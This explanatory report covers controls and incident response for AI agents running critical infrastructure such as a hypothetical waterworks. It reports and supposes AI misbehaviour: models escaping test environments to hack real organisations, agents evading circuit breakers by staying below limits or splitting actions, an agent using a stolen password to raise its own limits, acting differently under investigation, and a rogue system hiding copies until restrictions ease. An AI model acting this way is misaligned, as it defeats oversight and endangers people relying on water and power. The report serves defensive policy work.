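Once the breaker trips, the safer response would be to suspend the agents' permission to change pump schedules and to return the pumps to a fixed timetable, a few utilities at a time. Switching off the pumps would remove up to 200 megawatts of demand at once and eventually leave towns without water. For agents that spend money or write to databases, the equivalent is to block new payments and changes but still let the agents read data, so that staff can see what they were doing.

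The breaker should stay tripped until staff have found the cause and reset it with credentials that no agent can reach. Stock exchanges can reopen automatically after a 15-minute halt because the pause gives people time to reconsider, but a faulty agent may resume what it was doing.

#### Staying just below the limit

An agent that knows the limit could raise demand by 39 megawatts a minute and reach 200 in just over five minutes without tripping a breaker. A second limit on the total change over an hour would prevent that, though an agent could stay below both limits and act over several days. Breakers therefore work much better against sudden failures than gradual ones. Agents can also divide an action among many accounts, so breakers have to measure demand at a point all the accounts share, such as the regional grid connection.

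Keeping the limit secret helps somewhat. If the operator picks a new limit at random each day, anywhere between 30 and 40 megawatts a minute, an agent that stays at 39 will trip the breaker on about nine days in ten. The operator has in effect lowered the safe maximum to 30, since an agent that stays at 29 will never trip the breaker, and honest users lose some capacity too. Agents could search for the hidden limit by trial and error, but each trip would suspend their permissions and bring in a person.

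The magnet effect could be stronger among agents than among investors. If an agent can see that the group is near its limit, it has a reason to start its pumps before the others cause a halt, and 50 copies of the same model may reach that conclusion in the same second. Giving each utility a fixed share of the permitted change would remove the incentive to rush, since one agent could not use up another's share. Separate shares would also help if a hostile agent tripped the breaker on purpose to stop the others, because the operator could suspend only the agent that had exceeded its share.

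The December 2025 guidance for industrial plants and CISA's advice on AI-driven intrusions already include parts of such a breaker (fallback thresholds and pre-approved containment measures), but both address individual organisations. In the example of the 50 utilities, only the grid operator can see the total, and it would need an agreement with every utility before it could suspend their agents.

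## Responding when an AI system acts outside its instructions

After a tripped breaker stops a group of AI agents, somebody still has to find out why they misbehaved, repair the damage and decide whether the agents can start again. Computer security teams call this work *incident response*. NIST has published guides to it since 1991, according to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), but the guides deal with cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies had to respond to break-ins that their own models had carried out.

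Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. One target was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody knows how many escapes there were, but researchers at the companies speculated that there might have been hundreds or even thousands, which they could have ruled out by monitoring the tests well. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because the tests produce too much data for people to review.

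In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such events. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to organisations that use such agents, as the waterworks does.

### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA count a significant uninstructed action as a control incident even if the operator only implied the limit it breaches. An AI system's use of an engineer's password can therefore count even if the waterworks has no written rule against it. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

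Control incidents are defined by their source and cybersecurity incidents by their target, so an event at the waterworks can be either, both or neither.

| What happens | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A dirty probe misleads the agent, which sets a bad dose within its limits | No, the agent kept to its task | No |
| The agent finds an engineer's password and uses it to raise its own maximum dose | Yes | Yes |
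| The agent tries the password, but it has expired | Near-miss | Probably, since the attempt breaks security policy |
| The agent uses its own purchasing account to order ten tonnes of caustic soda that nobody asked for | Yes | Probably not |
| An attacker hides instructions in a maintenance report, and the agent raises the dose | No, the attacker instructed it | Yes |

The categories don't measure danger. The abnormal dose in the first row could injure more people than anything else in the table. Applying the categories also takes some investigation, because an operator who notices an abnormal dose can't tell from the screen whether an attacker planted an instruction.

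When it announced the guidance, NSA defined the term more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside the user's intent. That definition would include the attack through the maintenance report but might leave out an agent that broke its limits without affecting anything outside a test. Two companies using different definitions would get different totals from the same events.

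The concept of an AI incident is new. CISA's first exercise on AI incidents, which SecurityWeek covered, involved more than 50 experts and concentrated on events that endanger the AI system, its data or the systems it supports. An agent that broke into another company without malfunctioning would not have fitted the exercise's scenario well.

### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA drew heavily on existing security guidance. They attribute what is new to the fact that agents can act on their own and can behave differently when given the same instructions. The table separates existing guidance from what is new at each stage.

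| Stage | Practices | Familiar from ordinary incident response | New with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Least privilege, restricted networks, drills | Agents may copy their own model or coordinate in secret |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Logs and alarms | The monitor may be an AI model with the same weaknesses as the agent |
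| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Preserving records, isolating machines | The agent may behave differently when investigators repeat the task |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes | Removing the intruder, restoring a clean backup | A clean backup restores the same model that misbehaved |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Warning customers and authorities | The organisation has to report harm that its own system did to others |

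Most of the technical controls are familiar, such as running each test on machines that staff discard afterwards. Of the ten controls under the first practice, only telling the agent clearly what its task is and which limits apply has no link to earlier guidance. Ordinary software needs no such explanation. An instruction is a weak safeguard because the agent may ignore it, but it makes a breach easier to recognise later.

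The agencies also want operators to decide in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios, and to automate those responses. For example, the waterworks might suspend its agent's account whenever the agent tries to log in as somebody else. Before relying on such a rule, the utility should test it with people and AI systems playing the attacker. The agencies would have it use AI attackers only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems, because an attacking agent could itself cause a control incident.

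An AI agent may not repeat the behaviour under investigation, so investigators have to rely mostly on records made at the time, including the agent's instructions, the model version and every command it sent. Shutting the agent down could erase its working notes unless the utility keeps a copy somewhere the agent can't edit.

Ordinary practice is probably most misleading during recovery. After a break-in, a company removes the intruder, restores its systems from a backup and closes the gap that let the intruder in. If the waterworks restores its agent from last week's backup, it will be running the same agent that went looking for passwords. The utility has to change the agent's access, its instructions or the model, and then check that the change works. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the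 relevant risks. That suits a restart, which can wait for a meeting, but a decision to stop often has to be made sooner.

The agencies recommend that organisations score the severity of their incidents, but list a shared scoring system as future work. Without one, two companies may give the same kind of escape very different scores, and a government office receiving both reports would struggle to rank them.

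### What outside victims are owed

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance does advise developers to set up a channel for affected organisations to report incidents to them, and its eighth practice is to coordinate with those organisations. But both depend on the developer's goodwill, and the victim has to know whom to contact.

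Suppose an agent under test at an AI company breaks into a water utility's network. The utility sees an intruder using an IP address rented from a cloud provider. It can't tell whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign state or a test that went wrong, and the right response depends on which it is. The AI company may be able to stop the intrusion in seconds and hand over a complete record of it, which a criminal would not do. The most useful thing the company can do for the utility is therefore to contact it quickly, but the guidance doesn't require this.

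Operators of critical infrastructure would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 under the rule that CISA was preparing in 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA has sent the final text to the White House budget office, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* by the law firm Wiley. The waterworks might therefore have to report the break-in, while the company whose agent caused it could choose whether to report it. The rule may not cover some control incidents inside a plant. The unwanted order of caustic soda might be one, because the agent used a valid account and damaged no computer system.

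The workshop that NIST held on 14 May 2026 had already raised the question of who owes what to whom. Its report, IR 8621, records the views of more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the areas that need more work:

- updating NIST's general guide to incident response
- helping model developers prepare
- monitoring and collecting evidence
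- sharing information about incidents
- settling who is responsible for what among the developers, deployers and users of a model

The last gap would cause trouble at the waterworks on the first day, because the model's developer, the supplier that built the agent and the utility could each reasonably expect another to lead the investigation. The developer can see how the model behaves elsewhere, the supplier has the agent's instructions, and the utility has the plant's records. A supply contract could settle these responsibilities beforehand by naming who may suspend the agent, who must keep which records and how soon each must hand them over.

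Robert Saul, who leads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, told the workshop that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their response plans, according to the abstracts published by NIST (2026). Saul (2026) advises them to list every account and key an AI system uses, and to work out what they can isolate without disrupting production and what would happen if they did nothing. The waterworks could do this in an afternoon. It would find that it can suspend the dosing agent safely only if its old control loop still works.

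### Gruetzemacher's framework for loss of control

The October practices assume that the organisation can still shut its agent down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses cases where it can't. It divides loss of control into cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. Response plans can address only the first kind. The remedy for the second is to harden infrastructure beforehand so that containment stays possible.

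He then divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. *Accidental* loss of control happens without anything working against the responders, for example when several AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, or when a society has depended on AI for so long that it can no longer switch it off.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents and *escalation* for adversaries. The circuit breakers separate the systems driving one another and reset quickly. Escalation is a series of increasingly severe steps that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He argues that governments and companies can build the breakers now with little political difficulty, since markets and power grids already have them, whereas escalation needs authority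 at the level of national security.

Both responses cut off what AI systems need to run, such as data centres, networks and electricity. He sorts the measures into three classes.

| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversary | Collateral cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, limits on the rate of decisions | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | At most, the disruption of one data centre |
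| 1 | Emergency shutdown of AI across sectors, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power | Extreme, including possible collapse of supply chains |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production | Catastrophic, with medical care, food and water disrupted for billions of people |

The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is large. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident that outgrows one data centre will probably involve many agents or copies, so shutting two or three more data centres is unlikely to be enough. He generally rules out automatic breakers for Class 2 because it is so destructive that a false alarm would do too much harm.

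A Class 2 shutdown would stop the pumps at the waterworks, just as a hostile agent could. A Class 1 shutdown would do much less harm if the plant had practised running while disconnected. Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about whole countries, that officials will be readier to order a shutdown in time if they know people can live through it. He adds that this could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. That claim is more speculative because it assumes the system would weigh its chances and find them poor.

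Containment doesn't end an incident, which can resume if officials reconnect networks where a hostile system survives. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides copies of itself on ordinary people's devices and waits until the news suggests that restrictions are easing. No known system has done this, and he says the computing required may be excessive, but the scenario shows why his escalation steps stay in place for so long. He recommends that computers return first to a restricted "safe mode" even after an accident.

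### Telling an accident from an adversary

Choosing between a quick reset and lasting containment requires knowing which kind of incident is under way. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that the response should work even when both are poor. This is plausible for the first step, because a breaker trips when a measured quantity crosses a limit, whatever the cause, but it is much less plausible for the decision to reconnect.

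Past incidents give little reason to expect a fast diagnosis. Engineers took the first Triton shutdown for a mechanical failure, Knight Capital's staff misdiagnosed the problem in their software while it was still trading, and the investigation of the Iberian blackout took months. In the Knight and Iberian cases, no adversary was trying to mislead anyone. A capable AI system trying to keep running would have an incentive to make its actions look like a fault.

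Responders can also mistake an accident for an attack. In one of Gruetzemacher's accidental scenarios, AI systems deeply integrated into several kinds of infrastructure unintentionally begin to coordinate. He writes that the result would resemble adversarial action.

If adversaries are rare, even a good test would often be wrong when it flags one. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 incidents are adversarial and responders classify 90% of each kind correctly. They would identify 45 of the 50 adversaries but also mistake 95 accidents for adversaries, so about two-thirds of their escalations would be unnecessary. They would mistake the other five adversaries for accidents and quickly reset them.

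Responders can avoid some of this by treating every incident as possibly adversarial until they have evidence that it was an accident. In Class 0 this causes little disruption. If the waterworks' old control loop takes over when its agent is suspended, the agent can stay off for a month while somebody reads the records. In Class 1 the disruption grows with every day the networks stay down, and so does the pressure to declare the incident an accident. Responders would have the least time to decide in the cases where a wrong answer would do the most damage. A working fallback gives them more time, so it is more useful than a slightly better test.

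### RAND on preparedness and global shutdowns

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have studied the same problem from the government's side. According to Gruetzemacher's summary of their 2025 reports, Somani and colleagues proposed a framework for emergency preparedness that emphasises readiness within organisations and coordination among them, while Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning is urgent and outlined the institutions it would need. Much of this is ordinary emergency planning, which means agreeing beforehand on what counts as a loss of control, which signs should raise the alarm, and whom to call. These steps are cheap and would also help with lesser incidents.

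In RAND's *Day After AGI* exercise, participants played senior American national security officials responding to a wave of damaging cyberattacks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) They didn't know at first whether a foreign state or AI agents beyond anyone's control were responsible. This question shaped the choices they considered, since threatening a government is pointless if no government is behind the attack, and cooperating with a rival makes little sense if the rival is responsible. A role-play can't show how well any response would work, but this one suggests that officials would want to know the cause before taking drastic steps and might not find out in time.

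Vermeer, also at RAND, examined the most extreme options for stopping an AI system that had spread around the world: shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue system. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer found a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks spread across almost every country, and no one can switch them all off. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI system, though copies would probably survive somewhere. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy much of the equipment that hospitals and waterworks depend on.

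The specialised AI could either hunt down the rogue system or multiply until it used up the computing power the rogue system needs. Vermeer was unsure that the second approach could compete. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI built to hunt would probably need as much freedom as the rogue system, which would leave officials with a second system to control. No one has tested any of these measures, so a government can't depend on them as a last safeguard. Stopping an agent while it still runs in one data centre is far easier.

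### Near-miss reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a landing clearance and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

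The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA had no power to punish them, so in 1976 it began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Anyone in aviation can report a dangerous event to NASA. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and publish warnings and a searchable database. The system has received more than two million reports.

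Pilots who report violations to NASA also get some protection from penalties. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot sent the report within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Because the reports are voluntary, they show what kinds of problems occur but not how often.

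AI developers already exchange some information. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the May workshop, distinguishes this ongoing exchange, which is meant for learning and prevention, from formally notifying a designated authority of an incident. Aviation also separates the two. Airlines must report accidents to federal investigators, while reports of near-misses go to NASA.

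Adapting the NASA system to AI would take several changes. Confidentiality would be harder to provide because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the description of a test could identify the company even with its name removed. The receiving body might have to combine several reports before publishing anything, or withhold technical details, which would make the warnings less useful.

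Protection from penalties would need a new law. A pilot mostly fears the FAA, which can promise leniency. An AI company whose agent broke into a hospital's network fears lawsuits and perhaps prosecution, and an agency that collects reports can't waive either. A law could shield reports of near-misses from use in court while leaving companies liable for incidents that harmed someone. Extending the shield to those incidents would encourage more reports, but it would hurt the victims whom Parnes wants to protect.

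The law should probably also cover individual engineers, as the aviation system covers individual pilots. An engineer may notice a near-miss that the employer would rather not discuss, and may have signed a nondisclosure agreement. NIST could plausibly collect the reports, as NASA does for aviation, since it writes standards and doesn't punish anyone.

Someone also has to notice the near-miss. A pilot who almost hits a mountain usually knows it, but an AI agent's failed login overnight may leave only a line in a log. Asking the agent to report its own near-misses would catch some honest mistakes but little else.

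Infrastructure operators would benefit mainly from pooling their reports of near-misses. If each of 50 water utilities has one near-miss with the same model every ten years, a shared system would receive five reports a year, while no utility on its own would see a pattern for decades.

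## Keeping safeguards in working order: organisations, regulation and money

A near-miss report prevents accidents only if somebody then repairs the equipment or changes the procedure that nearly failed. Several of the accidents described earlier happened at sites that already had a suitable safeguard, but it was not set or used correctly. Buncefield's separate high-level switch was in the wrong position, staff on Piper Alpha often ignored the permit system, and somebody at the Saudi refinery had left the safety controllers' key set to allow program changes. Nobody notices during normal operation that a safeguard has stopped working, because it isn't needed then.

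Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether organisations can keep dangerous technology safe year after year. Engineers who multiply failure probabilities assume that somebody keeps testing the equipment, so the dispute affects every external safeguard against AI.

### Perrow's case for inevitable accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he set out a general theory of accidents based on four premises.

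1. Small failures are unavoidable, because no equipment, procedure or person is perfect.
2. Some systems have *complex interactions*. Their parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time.
3. Some systems have *tight coupling*. Each step follows quickly from the last, and there is little slack in which to pause, improvise or use a substitute.
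4. Safeguards are parts of the system too, so adding them creates further interactions.

In a system with both properties, some combination of small failures will eventually surprise the operators and spread before they understand it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

At Three Mile Island, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left the pumps' valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it and then stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Two of the failures were in safeguards: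 the backup pumps and the relief valve.

Perrow also thought that no style of management could solve the problem, because an organisation can't fully combine the two styles it would need. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and immediate obedience.

The argument's weak point is the word "inevitable", which is compatible with almost any accident rate. If a reactor has one chance in 10,000 of a severe accident each year, 400 reactors should have about one every 25 years, but a single reactor will probably never have one. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power altogether, and justifying that requires estimating how often accidents happen and how bad they are, as well as claiming that they will happen.

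### Organisations that rarely fail

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled technology with very few serious accidents. The group called these *high-reliability organisations* and spent long periods studying them on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

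Observations of aircraft carrier crews partly answer Perrow's dilemma about management. In quiet periods the crew followed the ordinary chain of command. When the deck was busy, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. In one often-told case, a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a public commendation the next day.

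The waterworks could copy part of this by letting the night operator suspend the dosing agent without asking anyone, and by never punishing an operator who suspends it needlessly. The rest would be expensive to copy, because an aircraft carrier has thousands of crew and a navy to pay for their training, while a small utility may have two operators.

The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records and did not compare them systematically with similar ones that had failed. It is therefore hard to say which habits made the organisations safe.

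### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American military's handling of nuclear weapons. He expected the high-reliability theory to do well, since the weapons had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion or war. But he found many more near-accidents in the archives than he had expected.

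On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

A case from 1968 supports Perrow's premise about safeguards. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. One of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion at the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, as they would in a Soviet attack.

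Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He also found that the organisations learned less from near-accidents than the high-reliability theory would suggest, because officers had careers and reputations to protect. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents. The record is consistent with both views, since somebody or something stopped each of these events before it led to a nuclear explosion.

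### How Challenger's engineers came to accept damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower kind of failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found damage to one. They analysed it and concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and the flights continued. When later flights also came back safely with damaged rings, the engineers began to see the damage as normal.

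The space shuttle *Challenger* was due to launch on 28 January 1986, in much colder weather than any previous launch. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. The cold stiffened both the main and backup sealing rings in the booster joints, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

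Vaughan found little evidence that managers had knowingly broken rules to save money or time. People had mostly followed the procedures, but the risk they considered acceptable had shifted with each safe flight. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

The waterworks' cut-off relay could lose its value in the same way. Suppose it trips on a dose that turns out to be harmless, so the engineers raise the trip point by 5% to avoid another interruption. Each such rise would look reasonable, but ten of them would put the trip point 63% above the original. One defence is to write down, before the agent starts work, which events will stop it, and to require anyone who then wants to continue to show that continuing is safe. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to wait had to show that launching was unsafe.

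### What happens when AI tightens the coupling

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) of RAND applies Perrow's theory to AI agents. Much of the agents' promised value comes from putting them into systems that are already complex, where they will act unpredictably and fast. Jackson concludes that people should assume "normal AI accidents" are inevitable, most of them far short of a national catastrophe.

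The other accounts lead to different expectations, and future accident records could help to separate them.

| Account | What to expect as AI speeds up plants and links them together | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Accidents from unforeseen combinations, even at well-run plants, some of them starting in the safeguards | Many fast, closely linked plants that run for decades without one |
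| High reliability | Accidents mostly at plants that lack trained staff, money and time to intervene | Well-staffed plants that do no better than neglected ones |
| Sagan | Near-accidents that managers explain away or keep quiet | Prompt, candid reports that lead to repairs |
| Vaughan | Staff who grow used to an agent's odd behaviour because nothing has gone wrong yet | Plants that tighten an agent's limits after a harmless anomaly |

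AI is a particular problem for the high-reliability account. The sailor who can stop a landing has at least a few seconds to see the danger and signal. If an agent acts within milliseconds, even the best-trained crew has no time to use its authority, and the habits the Berkeley group described would protect the plant mainly through earlier testing and maintenance.

Physical slack gives people some of that time back. If the waterworks' tank holds 24 hours of water, a bad dose may take most of a day to reach the town. But an agent told to cut costs might reduce storage to 6 hours, leaving staff about a quarter of the time to find the fault. The utility should set a minimum water level that the agent can't change. AI can also loosen coupling, for example by forecasting muddy river water a day ahead.

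### Licences, inspections and peer review

In some industries, regulators leave little of this to an organisation's own judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor and the people who operate it, and stations inspectors permanently at every plant. A reactor's licence also limits how long the reactor may run with a safeguard out of service. If one of two emergency diesel generators fails, for example, the operator typically has between three days and two weeks to repair it before having to shut the reactor down. Similarly, an airline may fly an aircraft with certain listed equipment broken, but must repair each item by a deadline.

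Such deadlines would suit AI agents. The waterworks could decide that the agent loses its authority to set doses and goes back to giving advice if the cut-off relay is out of service for more than three days. Managers who value the agent would then want the relay repaired urgently.

American nuclear operators added peer review after the Three Mile Island accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the results with the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Keeping the grades from the public encourages candour but prevents outsiders from checking INPO's work.

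The reviewers have a strong motive to be strict. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all nuclear plants, so every company has a stake in how well the others maintain theirs. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to this drop, but the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period.

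Peer pressure has failed too. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987 after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC stopping it.

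It would be hard to extend peer review to every waterworks. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, compared with a few dozen nuclear sites. If one team could review 20 systems a year, visiting each system every two years would take more than 1,200 teams. Covering only the systems that serve at least 10,000 people, which supply 84% of customers, would take fewer than 125. Companies that develop the most capable AI resemble nuclear operators more closely, since there are few of them and a disaster at one would hurt the rest. But they compete directly and guard their methods, so they might be reluctant to let one another's engineers in.

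### What the law requires in late 2026

Legal duties to protect infrastructure vary greatly between industries, and few of them mention AI.

| Rules | Who must comply | Legal force in December 2026 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber standards for the bulk power system | Owners and operators of large power stations and high-voltage lines | Binding, with fines | An industry body under federal supervision |
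| US drinking water law | Community systems that serve more than 3,300 people | Binding duty to assess risks and make a plan, with no set standard of security | The utility certifies itself |
| EU AI Act, on safety components in infrastructure | Suppliers and users of the AI system | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Mostly the supplier, though authorities can investigate |
| NIST's AI risk profile for critical infrastructure | Nobody | Voluntary and still in preparation | Nobody |

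#### Electricity

Reliability standards for American power companies were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005 Congress made such standards enforceable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The cyber standards cover network boundaries, staff access, changes to software and recovery plans. Companies have to review new security patches at least every 35 days and either install them or plan another way to reduce the risk. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day, and in 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations.

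The standards apply to programmable equipment whose misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. They would therefore cover a server running an AI agent in a major control centre, but set no particular limit on what the agent may do. They mostly leave out local distribution networks and would probably not cover a company that controls water heaters in 200,000 homes.

#### Water

Rules for water are much weaker. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to automated systems, and prepare an emergency plan. They must review both every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. The hypothetical waterworks would have to do this, but around 40,000 smaller systems do not have to.

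Water systems often neglect even these duties. In 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements, though the inspected systems may not have been typical. The agency's inspector general separately assessed 1,062 systems that each served at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97.

In March 2023, the EPA told states to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during their regular inspections of water systems. Opponents went to court, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October. Hinchman (2026) told Congress in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that efforts to improve the industry's cybersecurity remained voluntary. The EPA had identified significant limits to its authority over wastewater and small drinking water systems.

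After the attacks on water utilities in July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that the bill would let the EPA require utilities to fix weaknesses it identifies and make large utilities undergo cybersecurity evaluations. Senator Schiff's office argues in its *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) that current law makes the EPA responsible for protecting the sector but doesn't give it the powers to do so. Republicans and the industry have long resisted mandatory standards. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the responsible Senate committee, called the attacks frightening but said utilities needed more resources.

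Several water associations support having an independent body write standards under EPA supervision, an arrangement similar to the one for electricity. The Congressional Research Service notes that an attack on high-voltage lines can affect several states, while a disruption to a water system usually stays within one community because water systems are mostly separate. That difference would shrink if hundreds of utilities used the same AI agent or supplier. The research service also warns that collecting utilities' assessments in one place would give attackers a valuable target.

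#### The EU AI Act and NIST's profile

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of the few laws that deal directly with AI in infrastructure. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage the risks of these systems, document them, build in logging and design them so that people can oversee them. Users must assign competent people to that oversight. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

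It is less clear whether the duties would apply to the dosing agent. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health, which fits the agent. But its preamble describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the plant to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. The agent sets every dose, so it is closer to the plant's ordinary controls. Excluding it would be odd, because the law would then regulate an AI system that monitors doses more strictly than one that sets them.

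In the United States, NIST is preparing a profile of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. The framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary method for identifying, measuring and managing AI risks, and a profile adapts it to a particular use. A utility could ignore the profile without penalty, but it could still matter if insurers or large customers ask for it in contracts, or if a regulator later turns parts of it into rules.

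### Why operators spend too little

Operators pay the full cost of a safeguard but receive only part of its benefit. Suppose a new interlock would cost the waterworks $50,000 a year and lower the annual chance of a serious poisoning from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A poisoning would do $20 million of harm, of which the utility would pay $2 million and residents, hospitals and local businesses would bear the rest. The interlock would prevent an expected $180,000 of harm a year, so it is worth its cost to the town as a whole. But the utility would lose money by installing it, because its own expected losses would fall by only $18,000 a year.

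Making the utility liable for all the harm would correct this in principle, but a small utility can't pay damages larger than its assets and insurance. A binding standard avoids that problem by requiring the utility to install the interlock before anyone gets hurt. The standard still has to be affordable. An expense of $50,000 a year is about $4 per household in a town of 30,000 people but about $125 in a town of 1,000, where residents may reasonably prefer to spend the money on new pipes.

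Safety rules can draw money away from security. Hinchman notes that meeting legal requirements for clean water can take priority over cybersecurity in utilities' budgets. Crichton and colleagues found that unequal resources within and between industries strongly affect how well operators can manage the risks of AI, and recommended more help for those with fewer resources.

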